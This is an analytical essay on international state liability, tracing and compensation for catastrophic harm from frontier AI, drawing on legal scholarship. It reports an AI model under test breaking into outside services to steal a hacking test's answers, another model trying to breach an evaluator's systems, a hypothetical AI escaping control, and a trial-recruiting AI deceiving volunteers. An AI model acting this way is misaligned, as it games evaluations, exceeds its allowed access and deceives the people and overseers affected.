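In July 2026 an OpenAI model being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and at least three other services. Porcaro (2026) writes in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. The model apparently took only the answers to a hacking test. The UK's AI Security Institute reported the same month that another model had tried to breach the institute's own systems during an evaluation.

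*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) cites a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought that AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

A host state could not later claim that nobody had foreseen the danger, though it could argue that a survey measures only opinion and that the July breaches did little damage.

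### The limit to physical consequences

The International Law Commission restricted its articles to physical consequences to keep the subject manageable. It wanted to leave out harm from states' monetary, socio-economic and similar policies, such as a change in interest rates that ruins foreign borrowers. According to its commentary, the activity must have a physical quality, and the harm must result from that quality.

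In the Commission's example of a weapons stockpile, the articles cover the danger that the weapons will explode by accident because of what they are made of. The articles do not cover the danger that somebody will use the weapons in a war, because storing weapons does not entail using them.

A June 2001 draft of the commentary required the harm to arise "in response to a natural law" and "not from an intervening policy decision" (International Law Commission, 2001). The final text omits both phrases, which leaves slightly more room for harm that involves intervening human choices, although it keeps the stockpile example.

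The International Law Commission gave its 2006 principles on compensation the same scope as its articles on prevention, but added trade to the excluded policies. If an AI disaster falls outside that scope, neither the precautions set out in the articles nor the principles' call for the host state to arrange compensation applies.

The requirement of a physical quality was meant to exclude economic policy. A strict reading might also exclude all software, but models run on machines, and their output can open a valve or shut down a turbine. The requirement's purpose gives no reason to treat a flood differently because a program opened the dam's gates. On the more reasonable reading, the test is whether the damage follows from the operation of the AI system or from somebody's separate decision.

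### Five kinds of AI harm

| Case | Damage | Link between the AI and the damage | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An epidemic made possible by a model | Deaths and illness | A person uses the model's advice to make or release a pathogen | Disputed |
| A power grid disabled by AI-run attacks | Deaths and broken equipment | The AI acts on machines, but a person ordered the attack | Disputed, with a stronger case than the epidemic |
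| An AI system acting outside human control | Depends on what the system does | Nobody chose the harmful act | Yes, if it does physical damage |
| Mass unemployment | Lost income | Employers and markets respond to cheaper labour | No |
| Political persuasion | Changed opinions and votes | Voters make up their own minds | No |

In the epidemic case, the host state would rely on the stockpile example and argue that a model that can explain how to make a pathogen causes no harm until somebody decides to follow the instructions. The affected state could answer that the Commission was thinking of a government's decision to go to war, which falls under other rules, and that a terrorist is more like a saboteur at a chemical plant. Sabotage may give the plant's operator a defence, but running the plant is still a hazardous activity. This reply has a weakness, because the plant's gas is poisonous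 whoever releases it, while the model itself is not deadly. The affected state's case would be stronger if the developer had known that the model gave such help and released it anyway.

The link is more direct in an attack on a power grid, because the AI system itself sends the commands that stop the equipment. If a government orders the attack, it is responsible for its own wrongful act, and the rules on lawful activities do not apply. As Just Security, a website on law and security, explains, international law already forbids states from using AI agents to cause physical harm in ways that undermine another state's sovereignty.

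Private attackers are harder to deal with. Walton's *Duties Owed* proposes absolute liability for states that launch cyber attacks themselves and a duty of due diligence for states whose territory private hackers use. That duty would fall first on the hackers' state, which may not be the host state. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that state-sponsored hackers had used its model Claude in an attempt to compromise American government systems. If such hackers attacked a third country, the victims might have complaints against both the government that sponsored the attack and the government that regulated the model poorly.

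An AI system that escapes human control is the clearest case. No human decision intervenes between the system's operation and the damage, so the case resembles the accidental explosion in the stockpile. The July breaches would still not have qualified, because the theft of test answers is not significant harm to people, property or the environment. A similar incident that shut down a foreign hospital would qualify.

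The risk of mass unemployment does not make frontier AI development a hazardous activity, both because the loss is of income and because it results from the choices of employers and customers. The 2006 commentary favours compensating lost income, but only when an incident involving a hazardous activity directly causes the loss. Persuasion does not qualify either, because it works through people's minds. Even if it led to a riot, the rioters' own decisions would cause the injuries.

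The Commission limited its articles to physical harm, but the customary duty to prevent harm may reach further. Walton, drawing on a book by the Commission member Xue Hanqin, requires a close causal link but not necessarily a physical one. Luo (2026), in *From Compute to Coercion*, discusses foreign influence operations and surveillance that gradually constrain another state's choices without clearly breaking the rules on intervention or force. A state harmed in that way could still argue from custom, but not from the Commission's articles.

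### A duty to regulate catastrophic risk

Druzin and colleagues argue that states already have a legal duty to regulate the risk that AI will cause human extinction. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Experts do not agree on the probability of extinction, but generally accept that it is not zero.
2. Under the precautionary principle, scientific uncertainty does not justify delay when the harm could be serious and irreversible.
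3. This principle is a general principle of international law, so it applies beyond the environment.
4. The right to life obliges states to protect people from threats, including uncertain ones.
5. States must therefore regulate AI development.

The first premise is too weak to establish a duty to regulate. Almost any new technology has some chance of causing a catastrophe, and states can't be obliged to regulate all of them for that reason. The deep-sea mining opinion's test of "plausible indications of potential risks" is better because it requires some evidence. AI now meets that test, and the evidence includes the July breaches and the UK institute's report.

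The third premise is contested, and Druzin and colleagues accept that lawyers still debate the precautionary principle's exact content. The fourth is hard to apply to people abroad because the main human rights treaty on the right to life covers people within a state's territory and subject to its jurisdiction. The committee that monitors the treaty reads it as also protecting people abroad from foreseeable threats that start in the state's territory, but the United States rejects that reading and China has never ratified the treaty.

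For physical disasters, the duty to prevent harm leads to much the same result in fewer steps, because it already covers unlikely catastrophes and protects foreign states directly. Under either approach, a state would owe compensation only if it were at fault.

### General-purpose models and the lack of precedent

Calling all AI development hazardous would cover a great deal of harmless work, because the same model can write a school timetable, check a medical scan and find a flaw in a bank's software. The International Law Commission declined to list hazardous activities for a similar reason, noting that risk mostly depends on the particular application, the context and the manner of operation.

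A narrower definition can answer much of this objection. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* describes a proposal to cover systems that are trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations and have abilities well beyond those of earlier models. The second condition matters because better algorithms can produce the same abilities with less computation. This definition would exclude the timetable software but include the few training runs that could produce a new danger.

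American lawyers disagree about liability for similar reasons. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) presents a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, as users of explosives already are. Porcaro also favours strict liability, but admits that courts have traditionally reserved it for risks of physical injury and property damage, so data theft may not qualify. An article featured by The ALI Adviser argues for negligence because it can cover many kinds of failure, from poor security to a reckless open release. Strict liability is the better rule for catastrophes because victims could not easily judge a developer's precautions, but negligence may be enough for ordinary uses.

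The lack of state practice on AI is a more serious objection to a duty to compensate than to a duty to prevent harm. No state is known to have paid another for damage caused by a private company's AI. But a state can invoke the general duty to prevent harm without a precedent about AI, just as the International Court of Justice applied that duty to the climate without a climate precedent. States have accepted liability without fault, by contrast, only by treaty and only for particular activities.

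### What diligence would require of a host state

Applied to AI, the steps that the Commission expects for a chemical plant would look something like this:

- **Permission:** the developer needs approval before a training run that could produce dangerous new abilities, and again before a major change or release.
- **Assessment:** the developer studies possible harm abroad, and a public authority checks the study.
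- **Notice:** the host state shares significant findings with states likely to suffer harm. For a model sold worldwide, that could mean almost every state.
- **Supervision:** inspectors check internal testing as well as released products, since the July breaches happened during a test.
- **Emergencies:** the developer reports serious incidents at once, and the government can order it to stop.

Luo adds that a state could meet its duty of diligence partly by regulating the companies that rent out computing power, since they can identify customers, keep records, report defined high-risk activity and suspend access. The companies themselves owe no general duty of diligence under international law. Regulating them would help where a developer trains its model abroad.

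OpenAI was slow to recognise its part in the July breaches, which suggests that a developer's own monitoring cannot replace this supervision. A diligent government would need to judge for itself whether a test is safe, and have the power to stop an unsafe one.

### What the main host states do

US policy on AI has changed several times. According to Druzin and colleagues, President Biden's 2023 order on AI focused on matters such as fraud and cybersecurity. President Trump revoked it. California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic AI risk in September 2024, then signed a narrower law a year later that requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In June 2026 Trump signed an order on advanced AI, which GCSP presents as a step towards testing frontier models for dangerous abilities before release. An executive order is a weak basis for due diligence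 because a later president can revoke it.

China's 2023 rules require security assessments for many generative AI services before they reach the public. But the rules exempt services that companies do not offer to the public in mainland China, so a model sold only abroad could fall outside them.

The European Union, which hosts a few developers, has the most detailed law. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Druzin and colleagues object that the act does not directly address human extinction, though the EU's code of practice for these developers tells them to consider loss of control. The act defines systemic risk by its effect on the EU's own market, so its protection of people elsewhere is mostly incidental.

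The rules in California, China and the EU all give foreigners some protection, because a safer model is usually safer everywhere. None gives foreign governments the notice and consultation that the International Law Commission's articles call for, but a claimant would still have to show that this failure caused its loss.

A host state could reply that it has no settled standard to meet. The Commission says that national laws should incorporate accepted international standards, which help to show whether a state's measures are suitable. Few such standards exist for AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global* notes that India's 2025 guidelines are not binding, that Singapore has no comprehensive AI statute and that Brazil's bill is still before its lower house. The lack of standards excuses some uncertainty about the details of a test or a permit, but not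 the absence of a permit system.

### International agreements on AI

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, adopted in May 2024, is the first binding international treaty on the technology's risks. It aims to keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Druzin and colleagues note that it does not specifically address existential risk. A state that broke the convention would be responsible under the ordinary rules of state responsibility, but the convention does not require a state that took due care to pay for harm its companies' models cause abroad.

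At a summit in Seoul in the same month, 16 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also agreed to publish safety frameworks for their most capable models. They promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep severe risks below limits they would set themselves. These commitments are voluntary and do not bind the host states.

Druzin and colleagues report that in January 2024 UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged world leaders at Davos to adopt a governance model for the "existential threat" from runaway AI development. Such an appeal is not binding, though it may lead to a treaty.

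None of these texts creates liability between states for harm from AI. The EU has not even agreed on a special rule for claims against companies. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive that would have helped victims obtain evidence and, in some cases, let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The EU did revise its rules on defective products to include software, but those rules also cover only private claims.

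### Compensation across borders

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran 2026) identifies features of existing schemes that an international compensation system could combine: strict liability, a single party to receive claims, pooled funds and several layers of insurance. Tran does not propose a particular institution, because the political obstacles are too great.

One model for compensation is the no-fault scheme for COVID-19 vaccines supplied to poorer countries. People with serious side effects could claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless, even where courts were weak. Nuclear liability is another model, in which private insurance pays first and public money covers losses beyond it.

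Both are difficult to copy. Members of an AI fund would have to agree on what counts as an "AI incident", which is harder to identify than a reactor accident. They would also have to decide which party victims should bring claims against. Tran gives the example of a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American company's open model. If the chatbot gives harmful advice, the local firm is easier to sue but may be too small to pay, while the American company's liability is unsettled.

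Tran also doubts that governments should guarantee such a fund. Vaccines protect the public in an emergency, whereas frontier AI is largely a commercial business, so a guarantee could leave companies with the profits and taxpayers with the losses. This is a good reason to make developers pay into the fund first, but a weaker reason to leave foreign victims unpaid when the developers' money runs out. Tran accepts that public support is easier to justify where governments take part in the risky activity or benefit directly from it.

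Uncertainty about the chance of disaster affects compensation more than it affects regulation. A government can require safety tests without knowing whether that chance is one in a hundred or one in ten thousand, but an insurer that bases its premiums on the wrong figure may go bankrupt. An international fund could begin with fixed contributions from developers and adjust them as evidence accumulates.

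### Frontier AI compared with space launches

Spaceflight is the only activity for which states have widely accepted absolute liability, and frontier AI resembles it in some respects. Few states host the leading developers, just as few could launch rockets when governments negotiated the Space Liability Convention. People abroad can inspect neither a training run nor a rocket. The largest runs also need big data centres, where a host state can intervene.

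The differences between AI models and space objects are greater after a model is released. A satellite remains one object, while thousands of customers can adapt copies of a model for purposes its developer never considered. Falling debris harms people without anyone misusing it, but AI may harm them because a criminal misuses it or a hospital uses it carelessly. It may also be much harder to prove which model caused the damage. Governments accepted absolute liability for space objects when they had reason to expect small compensation claims, and no host state could safely expect the same of AI.

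States accepted absolute liability for space launches even though satellites were useful, so the usefulness of AI does not settle which standard of liability should apply to it. Walton, by contrast, favours absolute liability for activities with few social benefits and due diligence for valuable ones, which would point to due diligence for AI.

Absolute state liability therefore suits frontier AI best in one narrow case, when a system that its developer still runs escapes human control and does physical damage abroad. The victims have not chosen to use the system, no customer has altered it, and the host state could have inspected the developer beforehand. The argument for making the host state pay without proof of fault is then nearly as strong as it is for damage by a falling satellite. Where somebody else has adapted or deliberately misused a released model, it is fairer to hold the host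 state to due diligence and make the companies involved liable first.

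## Tracing harm from AI to a developer and a state

Even if a host state has regulated AI carelessly, another country can normally claim compensation only for damage it can connect to that carelessness. Suppose a Canadian company trains a powerful model and publishes its weights. A firm in Brazil removes the model's safeguards and puts the altered version online. A criminal gang runs that version on rented servers in Singapore and uses it to shut down hospitals in Kenya. Patients die, the losses come to $100 million, and nobody can find the gang.

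To claim against Canada, Kenya would have to prove five connections:

| Connection | Evidence | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|---|
| From the deaths to an AI system | Medical records and traces of the attack | The hospitals |
| From the AI system to a particular model | A copy of the model, or access to it while it runs | The server company in Singapore |
| From the model to its developer | Comparisons with known models, and download records | The developer and the websites that distribute models |
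| From the developer to a state | Records of where staff planned, trained and released the model | The developer |
| From the damage to the state's failure | Safety tests, permits, and proof that a proper check would have made a difference | The developer and the Canadian government |

If the victims sued the company under a rule that required no proof of fault, as the International Law Commission recommends for hazardous activities, they would not have to prove the last connection. Kenya would still have to prove it in a claim against Canada, unless Canada had accepted such a rule for itself.

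Even the first connection can be hard to prove. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) reports that when medical treatment involving AI goes wrong, courts cannot tell whether the doctor or the software caused the injury, even though a doctor reviewed the software's advice. Kenya would have a similar problem if the gang's members were skilled enough to have carried out the attack without AI.

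### Identifying the model

If police in Singapore seize the servers before the gang wipes them, investigators can examine the model. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which changes the model's internal representation of the text. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly each layer changes that representation and uses the pattern as a fingerprint that mostly survives retraining. When 14 source models were compared with a pool of 56, the method correctly classified all 98 related pairs and all 672 unrelated pairs. An older method, REEF, classified every unrelated pair as related at the same cut-off, so a court that relied on it could have blamed almost any developer.

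The new method is good evidence that two models are related, at least for the fairly small models in the test, but weaker evidence of which one was derived from the other. The score is the same whichever model investigators start from, so they would need release dates and download records to show that the Brazilian version came from the Canadian one.

Investigators who don't have a copy of the model can still test it if they can send it prompts while it is running. The method in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) checks whether a model's answers resemble those of its suspected parent more closely than chance would explain. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) gives each model 250 fixed prompts and compares the words that each rates as most likely to come next. In a test on five models that the Chinese company DeepSeek had built from other developers' models, this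 method ranked the true parent first among 33 candidates for one model and second for the other four.

One of the five had an American parent, from Meta. The test ranked a sister version of that parent first, so it identified the right company but the wrong model. For another, it ranked a different DeepSeek model just ahead of the true parent, by 0.47 to 0.46. If two candidates that close came from different countries, a claim could go to the wrong government. Models trained independently on the same data can also look as similar as parent and child. Wu and colleagues therefore warn against using their scores as "standalone proof".

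Developers can also plant a hidden mark in a model before releasing it, but the mark in *ForgetMark* (2026) fades as others keep retraining the model. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) instead identifies a model by its internal pattern when it refuses a request. This method identified the origins of 76 modified models with high accuracy, but it is vulnerable to attacks that break a model's safeguards. The Brazilian firm made this kind of change, so the method may fail when victims most need it.

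### What a developer's records can show

Identification is much easier when the developer runs the model on its own systems and can see who uses it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the American company detected suspicious use of its model Claude in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it mapped the operation, banned accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It concluded with "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the model against about thirty targets around the world and succeeded in a few cases.

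On this account, the attackers' state was China and the developer's state was the United States. A victim in a third country would have a more direct claim against China, and could also claim against the United States, but only by showing that poor US regulation had contributed to the attack.

The claim against China would need more evidence than a description of the hackers as "state-sponsored". In 2022 the International Court of Justice ruled on what Uganda owed the Democratic Republic of the Congo for its military operations there between 1998 and 2003. Uganda had illegally trained and supported a rebel force, but the court did not treat the rebels' acts as Uganda's own, because Uganda did not control them. Evidence that a government backed some hackers may likewise not prove that it directed them.

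Anthropic's records are probably the best evidence of what happened, but the company has an interest in how people judge its safeguards. The campaign's entry in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, relies on Anthropic's investigation, so it does not independently confirm the findings. Incident reports would be stronger evidence if an outside investigator could check the logs behind them.

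Victims may not be able to see such records. According to Kierans and colleagues, the EU's AI Act lets the AI Office demand internal documents from the developers of the riskiest general-purpose models, but gives claimants no such right. The EU's abandoned liability directive would have let courts order disclosure about some high-risk systems.

For an openly released model, the most important records may never have existed. The Canadian company might know who downloaded its model, but it would have no account to ban and no log of the attack on the hospitals.

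### Which state the harm comes from

A single AI system can involve five countries: those where the developer has its headquarters, where it trains the model, where the servers that run the model are located, where another company builds the model into a product, and where the user is. Because the International Law Commission's articles cover both planning a hazardous activity and carrying it out, any of the five could qualify as the state of origin, depending on whether the hazardous activity is training the model, releasing it, adapting it or using it.

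Even when the developer is known, it can be difficult to say which country's courts should hear a claim and which country's laws should apply. Tran gives the example of an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely linked the mayor to a foreign bribery scandal. The claim did not go ahead.

In a 2017 advisory opinion, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that people harmed by pollution from another state come under that state's jurisdiction if it has effective control over the activities that caused the damage (Braenden, 2023). Druzin and colleagues think the principle applies to any threat to life from a state's territory, including AI development.

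On this test, Canada would answer for the decision to release the model, Brazil for the removal of the model's safeguards, and Singapore for the rented servers. If the company had trained the model in a Norwegian data centre, Norway would have the weakest connection, since it might not know what the model could do. Canada has the strongest connection to any danger that was in the model from the start, because it could have regulated the release, even though it can't supervise a server in Singapore.

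Kenya would not have to limit its claim to one of these states. Under the *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* (2023), states share responsibility when their wrongful acts contribute to an indivisible injury, even if the contributions are cumulative. But Kenya would have to prove that each state committed a separate breach, and showing that their policies combined to cause harm would not be enough.

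### When deliberate misuse breaks the chain

Canada's obvious defence is that criminals, not its regulators, attacked the hospitals. Whether this works depends largely on the purpose of the duty that Canada neglected. If the duty was meant to guard against this kind of misuse, the defence is weak. Kierans and colleagues note that nuclear operators remain liable for harm that third parties do if the operators' security was inadequate, and argue that AI companies should be liable in the same way.

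Courts have applied similar reasoning to states. In the Corfu Channel case, Britain recovered its full claim from Albania, even though Albania had not laid the mines. After militant students seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice held Iran responsible for failing to protect it, although the students had at first acted on their own.

The chain of causation does break if the state neglected no duty. In the Congo case, the International Court of Justice awarded nothing for damage by rebels outside Ituri, the district Uganda had occupied, because Uganda did not control those rebels and had not breached any duty of vigilance towards them. Similarly, Canada would owe nothing if its regulators had checked the model properly and the gang had used it in a way nobody could have foreseen.

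Canada's case would be weaker if the company's tests had shown that the model could carry out such attacks and no regulator had asked to see the results. The Brazilian firm's role would not help Canada much either, because anyone can retrain a published model and a careful regulator would expect somebody to remove its safeguards.

Canada has a better argument if the gang could have used another model. In 2007 the court found that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide in Bosnia, but awarded no compensation because it was not sufficiently certain that Serbia could have averted the killings. Uganda relied on that judgment in the Congo case, but the court refused to apply it, partly because the 2007 ruling concerned only the Genocide Convention and partly because Uganda had been an occupying power. Canada does not occupy Brazil or Singapore, so Kenya could not be sure that the court would reject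 Canada's argument too.

### Shifting the burden of proof

In Ituri, the court reversed the usual burden of proof. Uganda owed compensation for a given injury unless it showed that the injury did not result from its failure to control the armed groups there. *Separate opinion of Judge Yusuf* objects that this required Uganda to prove a "double negative fact".

Canada would face the same difficulty if it had to prove that a safety review it never carried out would not have prevented the attack. But Canada would be to blame for the lack of a review, and Kenya would be even less able to say what one would have found. These are reasonable grounds for shifting the burden of proof to Canada once Kenya has proved that Canada broke its duty and that the gang used the model. The Congo judgment is only weak authority for this, because the court based its approach on Uganda's control of the district.

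A lower standard of proof can also reduce compensation. The Democratic Republic of the Congo's final claim was for more than $11.3 billion, and it received $325 million, about 3 per cent. Fietta's *ICJ Awards Democratic Republic of the Congo US$ 325 million* notes that the sum took account of the uncertainty that came with the lower standard.

Under the abandoned EU directive's narrower version, a court would presume carelessness only if the developer defied an order to produce evidence. This is fairer to a careful developer, which could avoid the presumption by handing over its files, but it does not help victims if the files do not exist.

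### Market share and shares of risk

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), two women claimed that a drug their mothers had taken to prevent miscarriage had given them cancer. They could not identify which company had made the pills. California's Supreme Court let such victims recover damages from the manufacturers in proportion to each company's market share.

Suppose the servers in Singapore are blank, and investigators know only that the gang used one of three openly released models. The Canadian model has 50 per cent of all downloads, and the other two have 30 and 20 per cent. Their developers would owe $50 million, $30 million and $20 million respectively. If the developer owing $20 million were bankrupt, the victims would receive $80 million.

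This method is weak because AI models are not interchangeable. *Manufacturers' Liability Based on a Market Share Theory* (Redemann, 1980) explains that the theory in *Sindell* was meant for interchangeable products. A popular model with strong safeguards may be useless to criminals, while an obscure one may be their favourite, so the developer of the safer product could have to pay more. International authority also weighs against the method. The Congo asked Uganda to pay 45 per cent of some of the damage because roughly that proportion of the country was under Ugandan influence, and the International Court of Justice found that this approach had "no basis in law or in fact". A developer's share of downloads is a similarly crude substitute for evidence that its model caused the harm.

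The alternative is to charge each party for the risk it added. This works for states as well as companies. Suppose now that investigators have identified the model, and that experts can estimate how each government's failure changed the yearly chance of such an attack:

| Reason for the risk | Chance of an attack | Share of the final risk | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gang could have used other tools | 2% | 20% | $20 million, which no state owes |
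| Canada allows the release without a proper assessment | Rises from 2% to 5% | 30% | Canada owes $30 million |
| Brazil ignores complaints about the altered version | Rises from 5% to 9% | 40% | Brazil owes $40 million |
| Singapore ignores warnings about the servers | Rises from 9% to 10% | 10% | Singapore owes $10 million |

This is fairer than market share because a government that took more care would owe less. But the numbers depend on the order in which the experts count the failures. If a proper assessment would have stopped the release, the Brazilian firm would have had no model to alter and the gang would have had none to run, so the chance would have stayed at 2 per cent. Canada's failure would then account for eight of the ten percentage points, or $80 million. Dividing climate damage among emitters raises the same difficulty, but there scientists have physical measurements to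 work from. Nobody has a comparable record of AI-run attacks, so the experts' percentages would be little more than informed guesses.

States could avoid the dispute over shares by making each responsible state liable for the whole sum, as the Space Liability Convention does. Kenya could then collect $80 million from Canada, which would have to recover what it could from Brazil and Singapore. This rule protects the victims better, but no treaty imposes it for AI.

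### A register of models

Host states could require developers to register a fingerprint of each powerful model before releasing it, just as states report their space launches to the United Nations. Storing the fingerprints would be easy, since those that Tang and colleagues use take up less than 0.3 megabytes each. Secrecy would be harder, because their method assumes that attackers do not know the test prompts. A trusted body would therefore need to hold the prompts and run the comparisons.

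A register would not help if the gang destroyed its copy or had used an unregistered model. Still, its advantage over market share and shares of risk is that it would create evidence before the damage occurs, instead of dividing the loss when evidence is missing. It could also record whether and when the host state had assessed the model. If the Canadian model's entry were blank, Kenya would have good evidence of a breach, though it would still have to show that an assessment would probably have prevented the attack.

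## Harm too large to compensate afterwards

The imagined attack on Kenyan hospitals cost $100 million, which a large AI developer could pay. Some disasters that people fear from frontier AI would cost many thousands of times more. No company could pay for them, so the threat of a lawsuit gives companies little reason to prevent them.

### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call people judgment-proof when they cannot pay what a court orders. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed how this affects behaviour before an accident. A person with $30,000 treats a possible debt of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because $30,000 is the most they can lose. Likewise, an electric utility with $100 million may build a nuclear power station that could do billions of dollars of damage, and spend too little on its safety.

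Suppose a frontier AI developer creates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a $10 trillion loss. (For scale, Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion.) The expected loss is $10 billion a year. A developer worth $500 billion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is $0.5 billion a year, or 5 per cent of the total. A safety measure that cost $1 billion a year and halved the risk would reduce the total expected loss by $5 billion a year but the developer's by only $0.25 billion, so a developer that considered only its own money would reject it.

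Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, expresses the problem in a formula. If *x* is the cost of care, *p(x)* the chance of an accident and *h* the harm, society does best when *x + p(x)h* is as small as possible. Someone with assets *y*, smaller than *h*, instead minimises *x + p(x)y*, and so takes too little care.

Strict liability can make this worse than a negligence rule would. In a footnote to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a developer with $5 billion could cause a $200 billion catastrophe and has a choice of safety programmes. The last two columns below follow from those figures:

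| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm | Developer's total expected cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic programme because it is cheapest overall. Under a negligence rule, if courts accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer prefers that one, since spending $50 million frees it from liability. If courts demanded the comprehensive programme, the developer would still save money by choosing the basic one and risking bankruptcy. On these figures, neither rule gives the developer enough reason to choose the comprehensive programme, which is best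 for everyone, although Ramakrishnan thinks negligence would give it a significant incentive to do so.

### When the payer is a state

A rich state can pay far more than a company. The US federal government collects about $5 trillion a year, so a $10 trillion debt would equal roughly two years of its revenue. It could borrow the money, but Congress would have to approve paying it to foreigners, which it has declined to do for the Marshallese.

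States may also respond less to the threat of a large compensation bill. Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that officials usually care more about political consequences than financial ones. A minister who approves a risky project may have left office long before anyone claims compensation.

An engineered epidemic or an attack that spread through computer networks might also wreck the host state's own economy, and its citizens would then compete with foreign victims for what remained of its budget. That is less likely after a chemical leak or a falling satellite, which usually leaves most of the responsible state unharmed.

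Even a solvent payer cannot repair every harm. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, note that a final judgment can come several years or even decades after a claim, and that judges sometimes limit liability because they consider an enormous bill unfair. Money for a death goes to the survivors, if there are any, and no payment can bring back a people's language after its last speakers have died.

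Human extinction would leave no one to claim compensation or to pay it. The expected compensation for extinction is therefore zero whether its yearly chance is one in a million or one in ten, so a duty to compensate afterwards gives nobody a reason to reduce that chance.

### Charging for near misses

Weil proposes making developers pay for disasters that almost happened. Suppose an AI system running a drug trial cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part and some of them fall ill. The company could afford to compensate them, but the system's deceit suggests that a more capable one might have waited for a chance to do much greater harm. Weil would let the court add punitive damages on top of compensation to reflect that larger risk.

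The method depends on how common near misses are. If 1,000 occurred for every $10 trillion catastrophe, courts could charge $10 billion for each, and a developer worth $500 billion could pay. If only ten occurred, courts would have to charge $1 trillion for each, twice what the developer owns. Weil accepts that the scheme fails if near misses are rare, and suggests that governments may then need to approve models in advance, as they approve drugs.

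American law would have to change before courts could apply the proposal. According to Weil's summary of it, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, punitive damages currently require malicious or reckless conduct, and no court has based them on harm that never happened. Weil also concedes that developers might learn to eliminate the small incidents without making a catastrophe much less likely. Courts would therefore have to check that the precautions against the small harm would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe.

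Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that judges and juries could consistently estimate the link between a small harm and a possible catastrophe, and suspects that companies would rather spend money on lawyers than on safety. After the OpenAI breaches of July 2026, for example, a court would have had to decide how much the theft of some test answers had raised the risk of catastrophe. Still, an imprecise charge would give developers more reason to be careful than no charge.

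### Compulsory insurance and a last insurer

Insurance can replace a remote risk of bankruptcy with a yearly premium. In Shavell's 2005 example, a person with $100,000 has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, the person can lose only the $100,000, so the expected liability is $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000, which is closer to the expected harm of $10,000.

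The law has to compel companies to buy this insurance, because a judgment-proof company gains little from insurance that mostly protects other people. Shavell also warns that compulsory insurance can make a company less careful. If the insurer cannot tell whether the company trains its staff well, the premium does not depend on the training, and the company has less reason to pay for training than when its own assets were at stake.

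Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, would make frontier AI developers strictly and exclusively liable for catastrophes, up to a cap, and require them to carry insurance. Trout expects the insurers to monitor developers closely, as insurers do in the nuclear industry. An American nuclear industry body once got a utility's top executives dismissed by sharing ignored warnings with the utility's board and the regulator. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, adds that policymakers should encourage a specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers, because ordinary insurers typically exclude such risks.

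Trout suggests that a liability cap much above $200 billion would probably reduce AI development rather than make it safer. Weil objects that a cap makes sense only if the main aim is to compensate victims rather than prevent catastrophes. Even as compensation, $200 billion would cover only 2 per cent of a $10 trillion loss.

Other proposals would spread the remainder more widely. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of AI insurance, recommends catastrophe bonds, which let insurers pass part of a disaster's cost to investors. Oxford Law Blogs describes a plan to make all frontier developers jointly liable for what one of them cannot pay, which would also give them a reason to monitor each other. But five developers worth $500 billion each could pay at most $2.5 trillion, a quarter of the loss, and paying that much would bankrupt the industry.

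Trout would make the government the insurer of last resort for losses beyond what insurers can bear. Developers would have to pay it a fee for each large training run, based on the estimated risk. Taking more care would lower this fee, unlike the similar one American nuclear operators have paid, which depended on a plant's maximum power output. The government's promise to pay would be worthless after human extinction, as Trout acknowledges, though the developers would already have paid their fees.

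### The 2026 model bill and foreign victims

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, does not cap liability. It would make every frontier developer that contributed to a model fully liable for any catastrophic harm the model causes. Catastrophic harm means at least 100 deaths, serious injury or illness to at least 500 people, more than $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer could not use the defense that its model had acted on its own. A company that published a model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

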